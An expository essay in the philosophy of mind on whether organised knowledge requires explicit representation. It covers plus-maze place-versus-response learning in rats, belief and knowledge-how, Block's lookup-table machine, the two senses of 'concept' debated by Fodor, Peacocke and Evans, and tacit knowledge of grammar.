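# Knowledge without explicit representation, and the two senses of "concept"

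## Knowledge, belief and representation: what the question asks

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a person, an animal or a machine can have organised knowledge of a domain, such as a town, a game or a language, without explicit internal representations of it. A representation is, roughly, an inner state that stands for something else, as a map stands for a town. One side holds that flexible competence needs an inner model of the subject matter. The other holds that knowledge is closer to a body of belief, held together by general expectations about kinds of things, and does not require an inner likeness of its subject. Both sides add to the confusion by using the word "concept" sometimes for a mental item and sometimes for a thinker's command of a subject. The debate is old in the philosophy of mind and the psychology of learning, but researchers can now also study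 the question in artificial neural networks, whose internal states they can record and alter while the networks run.

A maze experiment from the mid-twentieth century shows the problem on a small scale. A rat starts in the north arm of a plus-shaped maze and finds food at the end of the west arm. With practice, it runs there almost every time. It might have learned where in the room the food is, or it might have learned to turn right at the junction, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that has learned the place turns left into the west arm, while a rat that has learned the turn goes right into the east arm. In a version of this test reported in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze ...* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018), 14 of 24 trained rats went to the place and 10 made the turn.

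Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces such tasks to a dispute between two American psychologists. Edward Tolman held that animals form "cognitive maps" of their surroundings, while Clark Hull held that they acquire habits, in which reward strengthens the link from a stimulus to a response. Neither view won outright. Which kind of learning dominates depends on factors such as the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional state. Learning a place relies chiefly on the hippocampus, and learning a turn relies chiefly on the dorsolateral striatum. Practice can also move an animal from one to the other. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* discusses data in which ordinary rats shifted towards the turn as training went on.

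"Place learner" strictly describes only where the rat went. Tolman and his colleagues described what the rats acquired as "dispositions", one to orient towards the goal and one to turn right. The map is a further inference about what produces the first disposition. But suppose Tolman was right that the place learner consults a map. Both rats reach the food in training, but do both know where it is?

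### Knowing, knowing how and believing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* deals with knowing that something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses, such as a confident and correct call of a coin toss, but it does not rule out all luck. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and no repair of the analysis has won wide acceptance. "Know" may also have a weaker sense, accepted by some philosophers, that requires only true belief. For example, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the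 capital of Austria is usually counting right answers. In that sense both rats may well know where the food is, if rats have beliefs at all. In any stronger sense, it is doubtful whether the turning rat knows, because it succeeds only if the experimenter leaves the starting point alone.

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve reflection or doubt, since people believe, for example, that they have heads (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), most theorists think that what beliefs have in common is that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge always includes belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Colin Radford in which a man called Albert thinks he knows no English history,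 but when questioned he correctly gives the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and answers most of the other questions correctly. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he believes it tacitly, or that he does not know it.

Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing a fact about how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points to a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "that is a way in which you could swim". The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. The entry sets out the dispute that Gilbert Ryle began in the 1940s by arguing that knowing how and knowing that are distinct kinds of knowledge. His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how is knowing a fact under a "practical guise", meaning in a special practical way, and that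 the pupil does not yet know the fact in that way.

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, show that this dispute is separate from the one about representation, since someone who puts ability first can still accept inner representations. They go further than Ryle and argue that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how: knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact and use the representation to guide action.

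### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is an internal state that a system uses to stand for something, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons. The content is what the vehicle represents as true, for instance that there is food in the west arm of a maze.

A state needs more than a reliable link to the world to represent something. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, explains this with a deliberately crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If both a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp cause the state, it means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", and it can never be wrong. Real representations can be wrong, as when a scrub jay is mistaken about where its food is hidden. Representation also depends on use. The rings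 in a tree stump match the tree's age, and a passer-by can read the age from them, but nothing in the tree does, so they represent nothing to the tree. The most popular theories account for both error and use through biological function. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, or what the mechanism that uses it needs it to track, and it can fail at this as a heart can fail to pump.

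By such standards, a representation can be very simple. Certain marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske holds that such a system can represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria do not have beliefs in the full sense. On his account, belief would require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

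A map in the head would be richer than a magnet. Philosophers call such a map a structural representation, and Piccinini and Hetherington list five features it must have. Relations among the inner states mirror relations among the things they stand for; the states carry information about those things; signals from the things can activate the states; some of the states can occur when the things are absent; and the states can guide action because they have the other four features. Brain lesions are one way to check the last feature. Kosaki and colleagues found that rats with lesions of the hippocampus relied on the turn. This fits the idea that healthy rats use something in the hippocampus to find the place, but a lesion alone cannot show that the missing thing was a map.

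A representation is explicit when it has an identifiable vehicle that the system can use without first deriving it from other states. A navigation program that stores the coordinates of a station and a museum represents both positions explicitly, but the distance between them has no vehicle until the program calculates it. Piccinini and Hetherington instead reserve "explicit" for what an agent can easily put into words, so in their usage a rat's map is implicit even if it has a distinct vehicle.

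### Organised knowledge and the lookup table

Knowledge is organised when its parts support one another, so that the knower can handle new cases, draw inferences and correct errors across the domain. The evidence for this organisation is what the knower can do. For example, Goodman recounts that Tolman's rats handled a new case by working out shortcuts and running them without having practised the route.

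We can see inference when a knower combines separate pieces of information. Kosaki and colleagues gave their 24 rats an hour of free access to the reward pellets before one of the tests from the opposite arm. Only six rats then went to the old place and 18 made the turn, compared with 14 and 10 when they had filled up on their ordinary food. The maze contained no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned there that the pellets had lost their appeal. The researchers conclude that going to the place depends on the food's expected current value, while the turn is a habit that doesn't depend on that value. They think it unlikely that all the rats knew the place and avoided it because they no longer wanted the food, partly because the same rats had shown no comparable preference for the place when the food was still attractive.

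Another mark is that the knowledge can be used for a new task. A postman who learned a town by delivering letters can also direct a stranger or judge where a café would do well. When he hears that a bridge has closed, he drops every route that crosses it and expects more traffic at the next bridge along. He can make such corrections easily if his knowledge has the form of a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that moving a mountain north on a map changes both its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis at once, whereas someone who keeps a list of sentences has to infer each consequence. But a list more easily explains why people so often fail to make all the changes. Knowledge can therefore be organised to different degrees, as in the models Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, where a person's beliefs are stored in separate fragments and revising one can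 leave closely related ones unchanged.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that poses a problem for any purely behavioural test. English has finitely many words, so the number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite, though immense. Programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The questioner types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine's replies are sensible whatever the questioner types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

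Block's subject was intelligence, but his reasoning also applies to knowledge. If the machine prints a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, so the credit belongs to the programmer. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he says that a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

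The table's entries also do not support one another, and this lack of organisation is perhaps the more important failing where knowledge is concerned. The machine will appear to accept correction in conversation, because the programmers wrote the later replies to fit. But if the tape has a town on the wrong side of a river, someone must correct every string that contains the mistake. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, bears on its lack of intelligence. For any table that people could build, behaviour would settle the matter, since the table would soon meet a question that nobody had listed. Block's complete table has no such gap within its hour, so we have to look at how it produces the answers.

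It does not follow that knowledge requires inner representations, because Block excludes one kind of process without saying which kinds would be enough. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their inner workings differed greatly from ours. If anything, the table is a problem for those who equate knowledge with storage, because it consists almost entirely of stored sentences, which the machine matches by their letters without using what they are about.

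### Three claims about missing representations

The claim that a system knows a domain "without representation" can mean three things of very different strength. The strongest is that the system has no representations at all. Martínez gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder might compute where the ball will land and go there, or might simply run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity. On the second account, computation and representation play no meaningful role. The example shows how a fielder could do without a representation of the landing point, but the fielder still has to keep track of how the ball appears to move, and it is debatable whether that involves a representation of its motion.

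A more limited claim is that the system does not represent the domain in question, whatever else it represents. The turning rat may be an example. Perhaps it represents the junction or its own movements, but it need not represent the layout of the room.

The weakest claim is that the system has no explicit representation of the domain. The system may still be able to derive facts about the domain from other things it represents, or those facts may shape its processes as tacit knowledge, without being separately represented. For example, hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States. On the representationalist picture that Mandelbaum and Ballarini sketch, people tacitly believe he was not, because this follows easily from what they already believe.

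A system with no representations has no representations of the domain, and a system with no representations of the domain has no explicit ones, but neither entailment holds in reverse. If someone searches a network for a separate vehicle for each rule of a game and finds none, that is some evidence that the rules are not explicit there, but much weaker evidence that the network does not represent the game. The boldest claim, that a system has no representations at all, belongs to a wider dispute about cognitive science as a whole. Whether organised knowledge needs explicit representation depends mainly on the other two claims, that the system has no representations of the domain and that it has no explicit ones. One can accept either while granting that the knower has many representations of other things.

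### Two accounts of belief

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* defines representationalism about belief as the view that a person believes something if they have a representation with a suitable content that plays a suitable causal role in their thinking. Suppose that Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. On this view, Kai stores a representation with that content, and when a video about molluscs comes on days later, retrieving the representation leads Kai to mention the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from which the example comes, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture. They disagree about the form of the representations. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others have proposed something more like maps.

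Dispositionalism says that to believe something is to have the relevant pattern of dispositions, whatever internal mechanism produces them. If an alien, Rudolfo, settled in the United States, became a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaved in every way as a human would, it would seem natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knew what went on in his head. Early versions referred only to outward behaviour, which was a problem because what people do depends on their other beliefs and desires: someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. More recent versions refer to those other states too, and include dispositions to feel surprise or to draw a conclusion silently alongside dispositions to act. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare belief on this view to a personality trait, since a person can be extraverted without any single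 mental state making them so. A dispositionalist can accept that inner representations produce the pattern in human beings, and denies only that believing consists in having them.

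## Two meanings of "concept": a mental item and a command of a subject

Kai's belief that garden snails are hermaphrodites seems to have parts. Kai can also believe that snails eat lettuce, or wonder whether they sleep, and each of these thoughts draws on what philosophers call Kai's concept of a snail. Some philosophers use "concept" to mean an item in Kai's head. Others use it to mean something Kai can do, such as telling snails from slugs and knowing what to expect of them. This disagreement roughly parallels the one between representationalists and dispositionalists about belief.

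### The mental item

In the representational sense, a concept is a mental item, such as a symbol or a pattern of activity, that stands for a category or thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. These beliefs may cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If thinking takes place in a system of inner symbols, Sue's beliefs are complex symbols, and her concepts of Dave, Cathy, Ben and being taller are the simpler symbols that make them up. John Locke and David Hume thought that concepts were mental images, whereas in Fodor's language of thought they are more like words.

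Nicholas Shea, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, stresses that these mental items are physical things that carry content, as printed words do. When one thought leads to another, one physical state causes the next. Shea also holds that a concept must be able to take part in deliberate, conscious thinking. English speakers can hear the difference between r and l without having a representation of r that they could use in such thinking, so hearing the difference does not show that they have the concept of r.

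Atomism is the most minimal version of the view. Daniel Weiskopf, in *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content*, attributes to Fodor, Margolis and others the claim that having a concept is just having a basic mental item with the right form and content. If so, whether Kai has the concept of a snail doesn't depend on what Kai knows about snails, although that knowledge may help explain how the item came to be connected with snails.

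### The command of a subject

In the grip sense, a concept is a thinker's command of a category or subject, shown in sorting, inferring, explaining and acting. Margolis and Laurence describe a view on which having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. They list Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny among its defenders. "Cognitive grip" is a convenient label for what these philosophers call abilities, though Hubert Dreyfus uses "grip" in a more bodily sense.

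Dummett doubts that an inner item could explain understanding. An English speaker learning French can understand a French word by translating it into English. But Dummett argues that people cannot understand their first language by translating it into an inner one, because we would then have to explain how they understand the inner language. Similarly, if an image of a cat comes to mind when someone hears "cat", we still need to explain what makes the image stand for cats. Adding another inner item would raise the same question again, and we can avoid this regress by explaining the use of the public word directly.

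The argument works well against an inner picture that the thinker has to interpret, but less well against the items that Fodor and Shea describe, because nobody interprets those. The theories Shea surveys may be wrong, but they avoid the regress because they hold that an item stands for cats through its connection with them or its function.

Christopher Peacocke states precisely what a thinker must be able to do to possess certain concepts. One of his examples is conjunction, which English speakers express with "and". Let C be a concept that joins two thoughts, p and q. C is conjunction if, to possess it, a thinker must find three steps compelling without deriving them from anything else, and must do so because of their form:

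- from "p C q" to p;
- from "p C q" to q;
- from p and q, taken together, to "p C q".

This condition mentions no inner symbol. Peacocke allows that a state involving a mental representation may underlie the ability, but he does not identify the concept with that state.

Ruth Millikan is harder to place, because Margolis and Laurence list her with those who take concepts to be mental representations, yet in her 2000 book she describes concepts of things such as gold or mice as abilities to recognise the same thing again. The two descriptions are compatible if the representation gives the thinker the ability. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, also combines the two senses. He asks separately what sort of thing a concept is and what a thinker must do to have one, and he distinguishes concepts partly by their history and partly by what the thinker can discriminate and infer.

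### Abstract senses and bodies of information

A third use of the word comes from Gottlob Frege's theory of meaning. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but learning that Orwell is Blair is informative, while learning that Orwell is Orwell is trivial. Frege explained this by saying that the names differ in sense, the way each presents the man. Some philosophers identify concepts with senses and take them to be abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. (Frege used "concept" for something else.) Peacocke also belongs to this group, since he uses his possession conditions to distinguish these abstract concepts from one another.

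One of Peacocke's reasons for distinguishing concepts from mental representations is that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, perhaps because the sun will destroy us first. It sounds odd to say the same of mental representations, which have to be in somebody's mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that such a concept is a type of representation that has never had an instance. The Fregean also has to explain how people "grasp" abstract objects, which have no causes or effects.

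Psychologists often use "concept" in a fourth way. Piccinini (2009) reports in *Two Kinds of Concept* that Edouard Machery defines concepts in psychology as bodies of information that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most higher mental processes that end in a judgement. For example, someone's concept of a bird might include the information that birds typically fly. Shea describes evidence that such information takes several forms. People are slower and less accurate at classifying atypical members of a category, which suggests that they compare things with a typical case, or prototype. But children say that a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk, which suggests that they have a small theory about what makes an animal the kind it is.

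Machery concludes that "concept" covers too many different structures to be useful and that psychologists should give it up. Weiskopf answers, in *The Theoretical Indispensability of Concepts*, that Machery's own definition depends on the notion, because it is tempting to define a "higher" mental capacity as one that involves concepts. Shea keeps "concept" for the mental item and follows Millikan in calling the associated information "conceptions". Shea's usage seems more useful, because information about a subject also differs from command of it, as with the pupil who knows a way to swim but still cannot swim.

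In a discussion below Piccinini's online summary of his paper, Machery argued that psychologists want to know how people categorise and infer, whereas philosophers want to know how people can think about a thing at all. A prototype may help answer the psychologists' question, but nobody needs a prototype of a dog to think about dogs. Piccinini replied that the two groups are sometimes studying different aspects of the same thing. Margolis and Laurence consider whether it is enough to number the senses. This would remove the ambiguity, but people would still disagree about whether mental representations exist and how much they explain.

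### Fodor's case for putting the item first

If people have mental items and can also do things with them, we can ask which explains the other. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor argues that most twentieth-century philosophers of mind got the order of explanation backwards. He calls their view "concept pragmatism". In its simplest form, it holds that having a concept is at least partly being able to sort things that fall under it from things that do not, and to draw some of the inferences it supports. For example, someone who has the concept of a tree and hears that an old woman swallowed one should be ready to conclude that she swallowed something vegetable.

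Fodor holds instead that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs. If Granny's favourite animals happen to be dogs, thinking about them as Granny's favourites is not enough. In his wider theory, a person can think about dogs as dogs because they have an inner symbol with the right connection to dogs. He treats sorting and inferring as things people do with thoughts they can already have.

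Fodor first asks which inferences a person must be ready to draw to have the concept of a tree. If every inference about trees counts, two people with different beliefs about trees have different concepts, so they cannot disagree about the same thing. If only some count, there must be a principled way to tell which inferences belong to the concept and which merely reflect what people believe about trees, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one.

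He also argues that abilities do not combine in the way thoughts do. A sorting condition cannot reasonably require people to recognise every dog in all circumstances, so it can require only that they recognise good examples in good conditions. But blue things are easiest to spot in daylight, and birds that fly at night are easiest to spot at night. Someone good at spotting each may therefore be bad at spotting night-flying bluebirds, an imaginary species of Fodor's, although anyone who can think about the two features can think about a bird that has both. The example is a bigger problem for sorting than for inferring, because someone who can draw inferences from "blue" and from "flies at night" can usually draw them from the combination.

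Fodor's newest objection is that ability accounts are circular. Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. A person with the concept of a barking thing but no concept of a dog could then separate dogs from everything else without a mistake. We might distinguish this person from someone who uses the concept of a dog by asking how each would sort a dog that did not bark. This test fails for triangles, because every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle. A person who sorts by angles and a person who sorts by sides will therefore agree about all of them. Fodor concludes that sorting shows possession of the concept of a triangle only if the person sorts things *as triangles*, which requires already having the concept.

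Fodor finds a similar circularity in Peacocke's account of "and". English speakers accept the step from "John swims and Mary swims" to "John swims" because they know what "and" means. But then they already have the concept of conjunction, so having it cannot consist in accepting the step. Peacocke requires them to accept the step because of its form. Fodor replies that the logical form includes "and", so recognising that form requires the concept, while grammatical form alone does not make an inference valid. Peacocke cannot drop the requirement, since someone might accept such steps by reflex, or because of a strange disease, without understanding them.

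### Replies to the charge of circularity

Weiskopf and William Bechtel answered Fodor in 2004, arguing that neither circle is real. Erenfryd (2021), in *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, reconstructs the circularity arguments premise by premise and finds that they rely on a reading of the ability view in which a learner has to represent a rule of inference, or at least understand each sentence separately before connecting it with others. Erenfryd describes a learner with no concepts at all, who makes sounds in various situations while other people correct her. At first the sounds mean nothing. Eventually she makes them in the right circumstances and moves from one to another as competent speakers do. She has acquired the concept by acquiring the ability, without having to consult a rule that already contained it.

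Erenfryd also objects that Fodor expects sorting ability alone to identify a concept, when a pragmatist can require inferential abilities as well. The person who sorts by angles and the person who sorts by sides pick out the same figures, but each will find some conclusions obvious that the other has to work out.

Colin McGinn raises a different objection in *Fodor on Concept Possession*. Fodor defines having a concept as being able to think about something, and McGinn points out that this is itself an ability, which makes Fodor a kind of pragmatist. A paralysed man has legs but cannot walk, and McGinn argues that a concept is likewise more basic than the ability to think with it. If Fodor added that the person must think about dogs *by having the concept of a dog*, McGinn says, the definition would be circular. If McGinn is right, those who treat the mental item as primary should say that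 having a concept is having that item, whatever the thinker can do with it.

The example of Erenfryd's learner is a good answer to the claim that ability accounts have to be circular. But it does not show that ability comes first, since Fodor could say that the training worked by giving the learner an inner symbol. It also leaves open how understanding differs from a mere reflex. Perhaps the difference is how well organised the ability is. A person who understands "and" can use it in new sentences, notice when they have misused it and explain the mistake, whereas someone with only a reflex can only accept the steps that trigger it.

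### The generality constraint

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition on having concepts that both camps now claim as their own. If someone can think that *a* is F and has a concept of being G, they must also be able to think that *a* is G. For example, a child who thinks that the cat is hungry and the dog is asleep must also be able to think that the dog is hungry and the cat is asleep. A tourist who has learned one sentence from a phrasebook as a block of sound cannot rearrange it this way, and so does not show command of its parts.

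Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor argues that we should expect this if thoughts are built from reusable items, because the two thoughts contain the same items in a different order. He rules out any theory of concepts that cannot explain this ability.

Evans preferred to explain the structure of thoughts through abilities. On his account, to think that the cat is asleep is to exercise two abilities together, one of which the child uses in every other thought about the cat. Fodor's bluebird example does not refute this, because it concerns the ability to recognise things, and Evans was writing about the ability to think of them. Evans's Generality Constraint describes what a thinker must be able to do but leaves open whether reusable inner items are the only way to do it.

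However, it does count against the strongest form of atomism. Stainton and Viger (2000) quote Fodor's principle that having one concept never requires having any other. *Lessons in Mentalese*, a review of the same book in Times Higher Education, objects that an item could not stand for a property unless it could join other items to make a complete thought, so nobody could have only one concept. This objection is compatible with a weaker principle that having the concept of a dog requires having some other concepts, but no particular one.

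### Implicit and explicit concepts

Piccinini divides concepts into implicit and explicit ones. He takes both to be mental representations, so the distinction falls within the representational sense. People share implicit concepts with other animals and use them to recognise things and form expectations. Explicit concepts work together with language and let people apply definitions, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and think about things such as black holes and parliaments. People have both kinds of concept for a category they have a word for, such as dogs. As in his work with Hetherington, "explicit" concerns what someone can put into words.

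His evidence includes an experiment in which speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish named 60 containers and grouped them by similarity. The three languages often divided the containers in conflicting ways, yet all the speakers grouped them in much the same way. Children cannot pass a spoken test about another person's false belief until they are about four, but infants of 15 months respond to events in ways that suggest they are sensitive to the difference between true and false beliefs. Touch typists generally cannot recall how the keys are arranged.

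These cases show that what people can say often doesn't match what they can do. They don't by themselves establish that people have two kinds of mental item, and Piccinini acknowledges that two separate systems could in principle contain concepts of the same kind. He therefore adds arguments about language, for example that a concept must have a special format to fit into a grammatical sentence. A dispositionalist could accept the experiments and say only that the typist has one ability and lacks another.

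### Having one without the other

The two senses of "concept" allow four combinations: a person can have the item, the command, both, or neither. In the table, "item" means a representation the person can use in deliberate thought, as Shea requires.

| | Good command | Little or no command |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the item** | A dog breeder thinks about dogs, recognises the breeds and knows how to handle them. | A man worries about his arthritis but believes that it is a disease of the muscles. |
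| **Lacks the item** | A small child can always tell "rock" from "lock" but has never thought about the sound r. | A man has never come across galloon, a kind of trimming, or heard the word. |

The man with arthritis is wrong about where the disease occurs, but his worry is still about arthritis. According to the theories of content that Shea describes, what his concept stands for depends mainly on its connection with the world, so he can be badly mistaken and still have the mental item. Command of a subject comes in degrees, and his is poor but not absent, since he may know that arthritis is painful and that a doctor can treat it. Similarly, a child learning arithmetic may be able to think about division while still supposing that halving a number repeatedly will eventually give zero.

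The child who can tell "rock" from "lock" has a command of the sound, but only for hearing it. She probably also has some perceptual representation of it, even if she cannot use this in deliberate thought. She therefore has command without a concept in Shea's sense, but we cannot assume that she has command without any representation. It is much harder to establish whether cases of that kind exist.

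It is easy to miss this difficulty if "concept" changes its meaning in the middle of an argument:

1. A child who can recognise dogs and knows what to expect of them has the concept of a dog.
2. A concept is a mental item that stands for a category.
3. Therefore, the child has a mental item that stands for dogs.

The first premise is plausible if "concept" means command of a subject, and the second is true by definition if it means a mental item. But the conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both. If "concept" means a mental item in the first premise too, the argument is circular. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument needs the further premise that no child could do these things without such an item. Critics of the ability view argue for something close to this premise when they say that inner representations best explain our abilities.

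People make the opposite mistake when they argue that because the man can think about arthritis, he has the concept, and therefore must understand what arthritis is. People can make the same mistake when researchers find a direction in a neural network's activity that corresponds to some subject and call it the network's "concept" of that subject.

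## Explicit and tacit knowledge: what it takes for a rule to be in a system

A touch typist who cannot recall how the keys are arranged still hits the right ones, so practice must have left some trace of the arrangement in the typist's nervous system. That trace need not be a diagram of the keyboard or a list of keys. A system can conform to a rule because it stores the rule and looks it up, or because its parts are connected in a way that produces the behaviour the rule requires. In the second case, philosophers may still credit the system with tacit knowledge of the rule. It is hard to say when they should, since a falling stone also conforms to a law.

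### Tests of explicitness

Cyc, an artificial intelligence project that began in the 1980s, is a clear case of explicit knowledge. Its programmers wrote facts and rules into a database, and the program retrieves them as it works. When asked for the capital of France, a question-answering system of this type answers "Paris" because it has found a statement of that fact. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that a neural network has no such database. How it processes an input depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units, and a single weight generally doesn't correspond to a single rule. One test of explicitness, then, is whether a fact or rule has a separate representation that the system can find and use.

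An explicit representation must have a separate vehicle, and its user must be able to extract the information easily. A printed telephone directory has an entry for every subscriber. A reader can use a name to find a number in seconds, but may have to go through the whole book to find the name that goes with a number. In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a particular user needs to extract the information. By this measure, the numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, at least for anyone who hasn't memorised the powers of five. But ease of use isn't enough on its own, since a pocket calculator multiplies 23 by 57 in an instant without having stored the product.

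Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, start from the ordinary meanings of "implicit" and "explicit". Someone who says that a man is a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried without saying so. Dienes and Perner count a fact as explicitly represented if some internal state has the function of indicating just that fact. The system must also be able to go into another state when the fact does not hold, or when the system leaves open whether it holds. A fact is implicit if nothing represents it explicitly but it has to be true for the person to know what they explicitly know.

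On this account, knowledge can be explicit in some respects and implicit in others. Suppose someone knows that the animal in front of them is a cat. This knowledge has a content (this is a cat), an attitude to the content (knowing it, as opposed to wishing it) and a self who has the attitude. The content may be explicit while the attitude and the self remain implicit in how the mind uses the content. The person acts on the representation as a record of how things are, without having to represent it as knowledge. They may also represent the content as known, and may then represent themselves as the person who knows it. Dienes and Perner regard these reflective states as the clearest cases of explicit knowledge.

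The content also has layers: a property (being a cat), an individual (this animal), the claim that the individual has the property, and the fact that the claim is true at the present time. Dienes and Perner argue that these can become explicit only in roughly that order. They suggest that only the property is explicit when an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice it. People who are then asked to name milk products mention butter more often than they otherwise would, but they do not give it when asked which word just appeared. Their minds represent the word without representing that it appeared. They do better when told to guess, perhaps because they can then say whatever comes to mind. A child who knows that she is pretending a banana is a telephone also needs the last layer, because she has to represent a claim without taking it to be true.

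These distinctions help explain why psychologists often test for explicit knowledge by asking people what they know, and why the results can mislead. Steiner observes in *Mental Explicitness* that conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control may show that a person's attitude is explicit, but that we need other criteria to show that a content is explicitly represented. The visual system processes much information that never becomes conscious, and it may represent some of that information explicitly. The typist's inability to describe the keyboard is therefore weak evidence about how the typist's brain stores the layout.

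### Grammar and states that are not quite beliefs

Noam Chomsky made tacit knowledge central to linguistics. English speakers understand at once that in "John is eager to please" John does the pleasing, while in "John is easy to please" other people please him. Chomsky explained such abilities in the 1960s by saying that speakers know a grammar, a system of rules that gives each sentence its structure. Most speakers could not state these rules and would not recognise them if a linguist stated them.

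Calling this knowledge "belief" is awkward. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich introduced the term "subdoxastic states" for psychological states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. People can usually become aware of what they believe, but not of the rules of their grammar. Beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs in inference, while subdoxastic states hardly do. A linguist might believe that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is badly mistaken. She may unconsciously use that rule whenever she speaks, but she can't conclude from it that Chomsky is mistaken until she discovers the rule through research.

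Gareth Evans made a similar point about a rat that avoids a poisonous food. The rat's state serves only to keep it away from that food. A man who believes the food is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, but also to warn a friend or murder an enemy. Tacit knowledge can thus have very little connection with anything else the person knows, even when it is well organised within its own domain, as a grammar is when it covers endlessly many new sentences.

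W. V. Quine had a more basic doubt. Different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so if speakers cannot say which rules they follow, it is unclear what would make it true that one set guides them while another merely fits their behaviour. Budding describes the same problem for a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour.

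### A hundred sentences and twenty words

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans answered Quine's doubt with a language small enough to examine completely. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. Let us say that "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald and "Ga" that John is happy.

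A linguist could describe this language by listing all 100 sentences with their meanings, or could write ten clauses for the names (such as "*a* stands for John"), ten for the predicates (such as "*F* applies to bald things") and a general rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing named. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. Two hypothetical speakers, Ann and Ben, understand all 100 sentences. Ann has a separate link from each sentence to its meaning. Ben has 20 links, one for each word, and uses his link for *a* in all ten sentences that contain it.

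Ann and Ben understand the same sentences, but they would have learned the language differently. Suppose they began with the ten sentences that contain *a* and the ten that contain *F*, which makes 19 sentences because "Fa" is in both groups. Ben could work out what each word contributes by comparing the meanings of these sentences, and he would then understand the other 81 the first time he heard them, while Ann would have to learn them one at a time.

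They would also lose the language differently. If a small stroke destroyed one of Ann's links, she would no longer understand one sentence, say "Ga", but would still understand the other 99. If it destroyed Ben's link for *a*, he would lose all ten sentences that contain *a*. Ann would lose the same ten only if all ten of their links failed. If ten of her links failed at random, the chance that the ten lost sentences would share a word is about one in 865 billion.

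The same difference appears when someone corrects them. If Ben learns from a single sentence that *a* really stands for John's brother, he can reinterpret all ten sentences containing *a* by changing one link, whereas Ann has to change ten.

Each of these patterns could mislead us. Ann might learn by noticing shared words but then store 100 finished links, so she would learn as Ben does but lose sentences one at a time. Ben's stroke might have left him unable to hear the sound of *a* without affecting his knowledge of what it means. The evidence is most convincing when learning, loss and revision all point to the same structure. Still, these patterns provide an answer to Quine, because they can show which of two theories matches the causes of a speaker's understanding, even when both fit all the same sentences.

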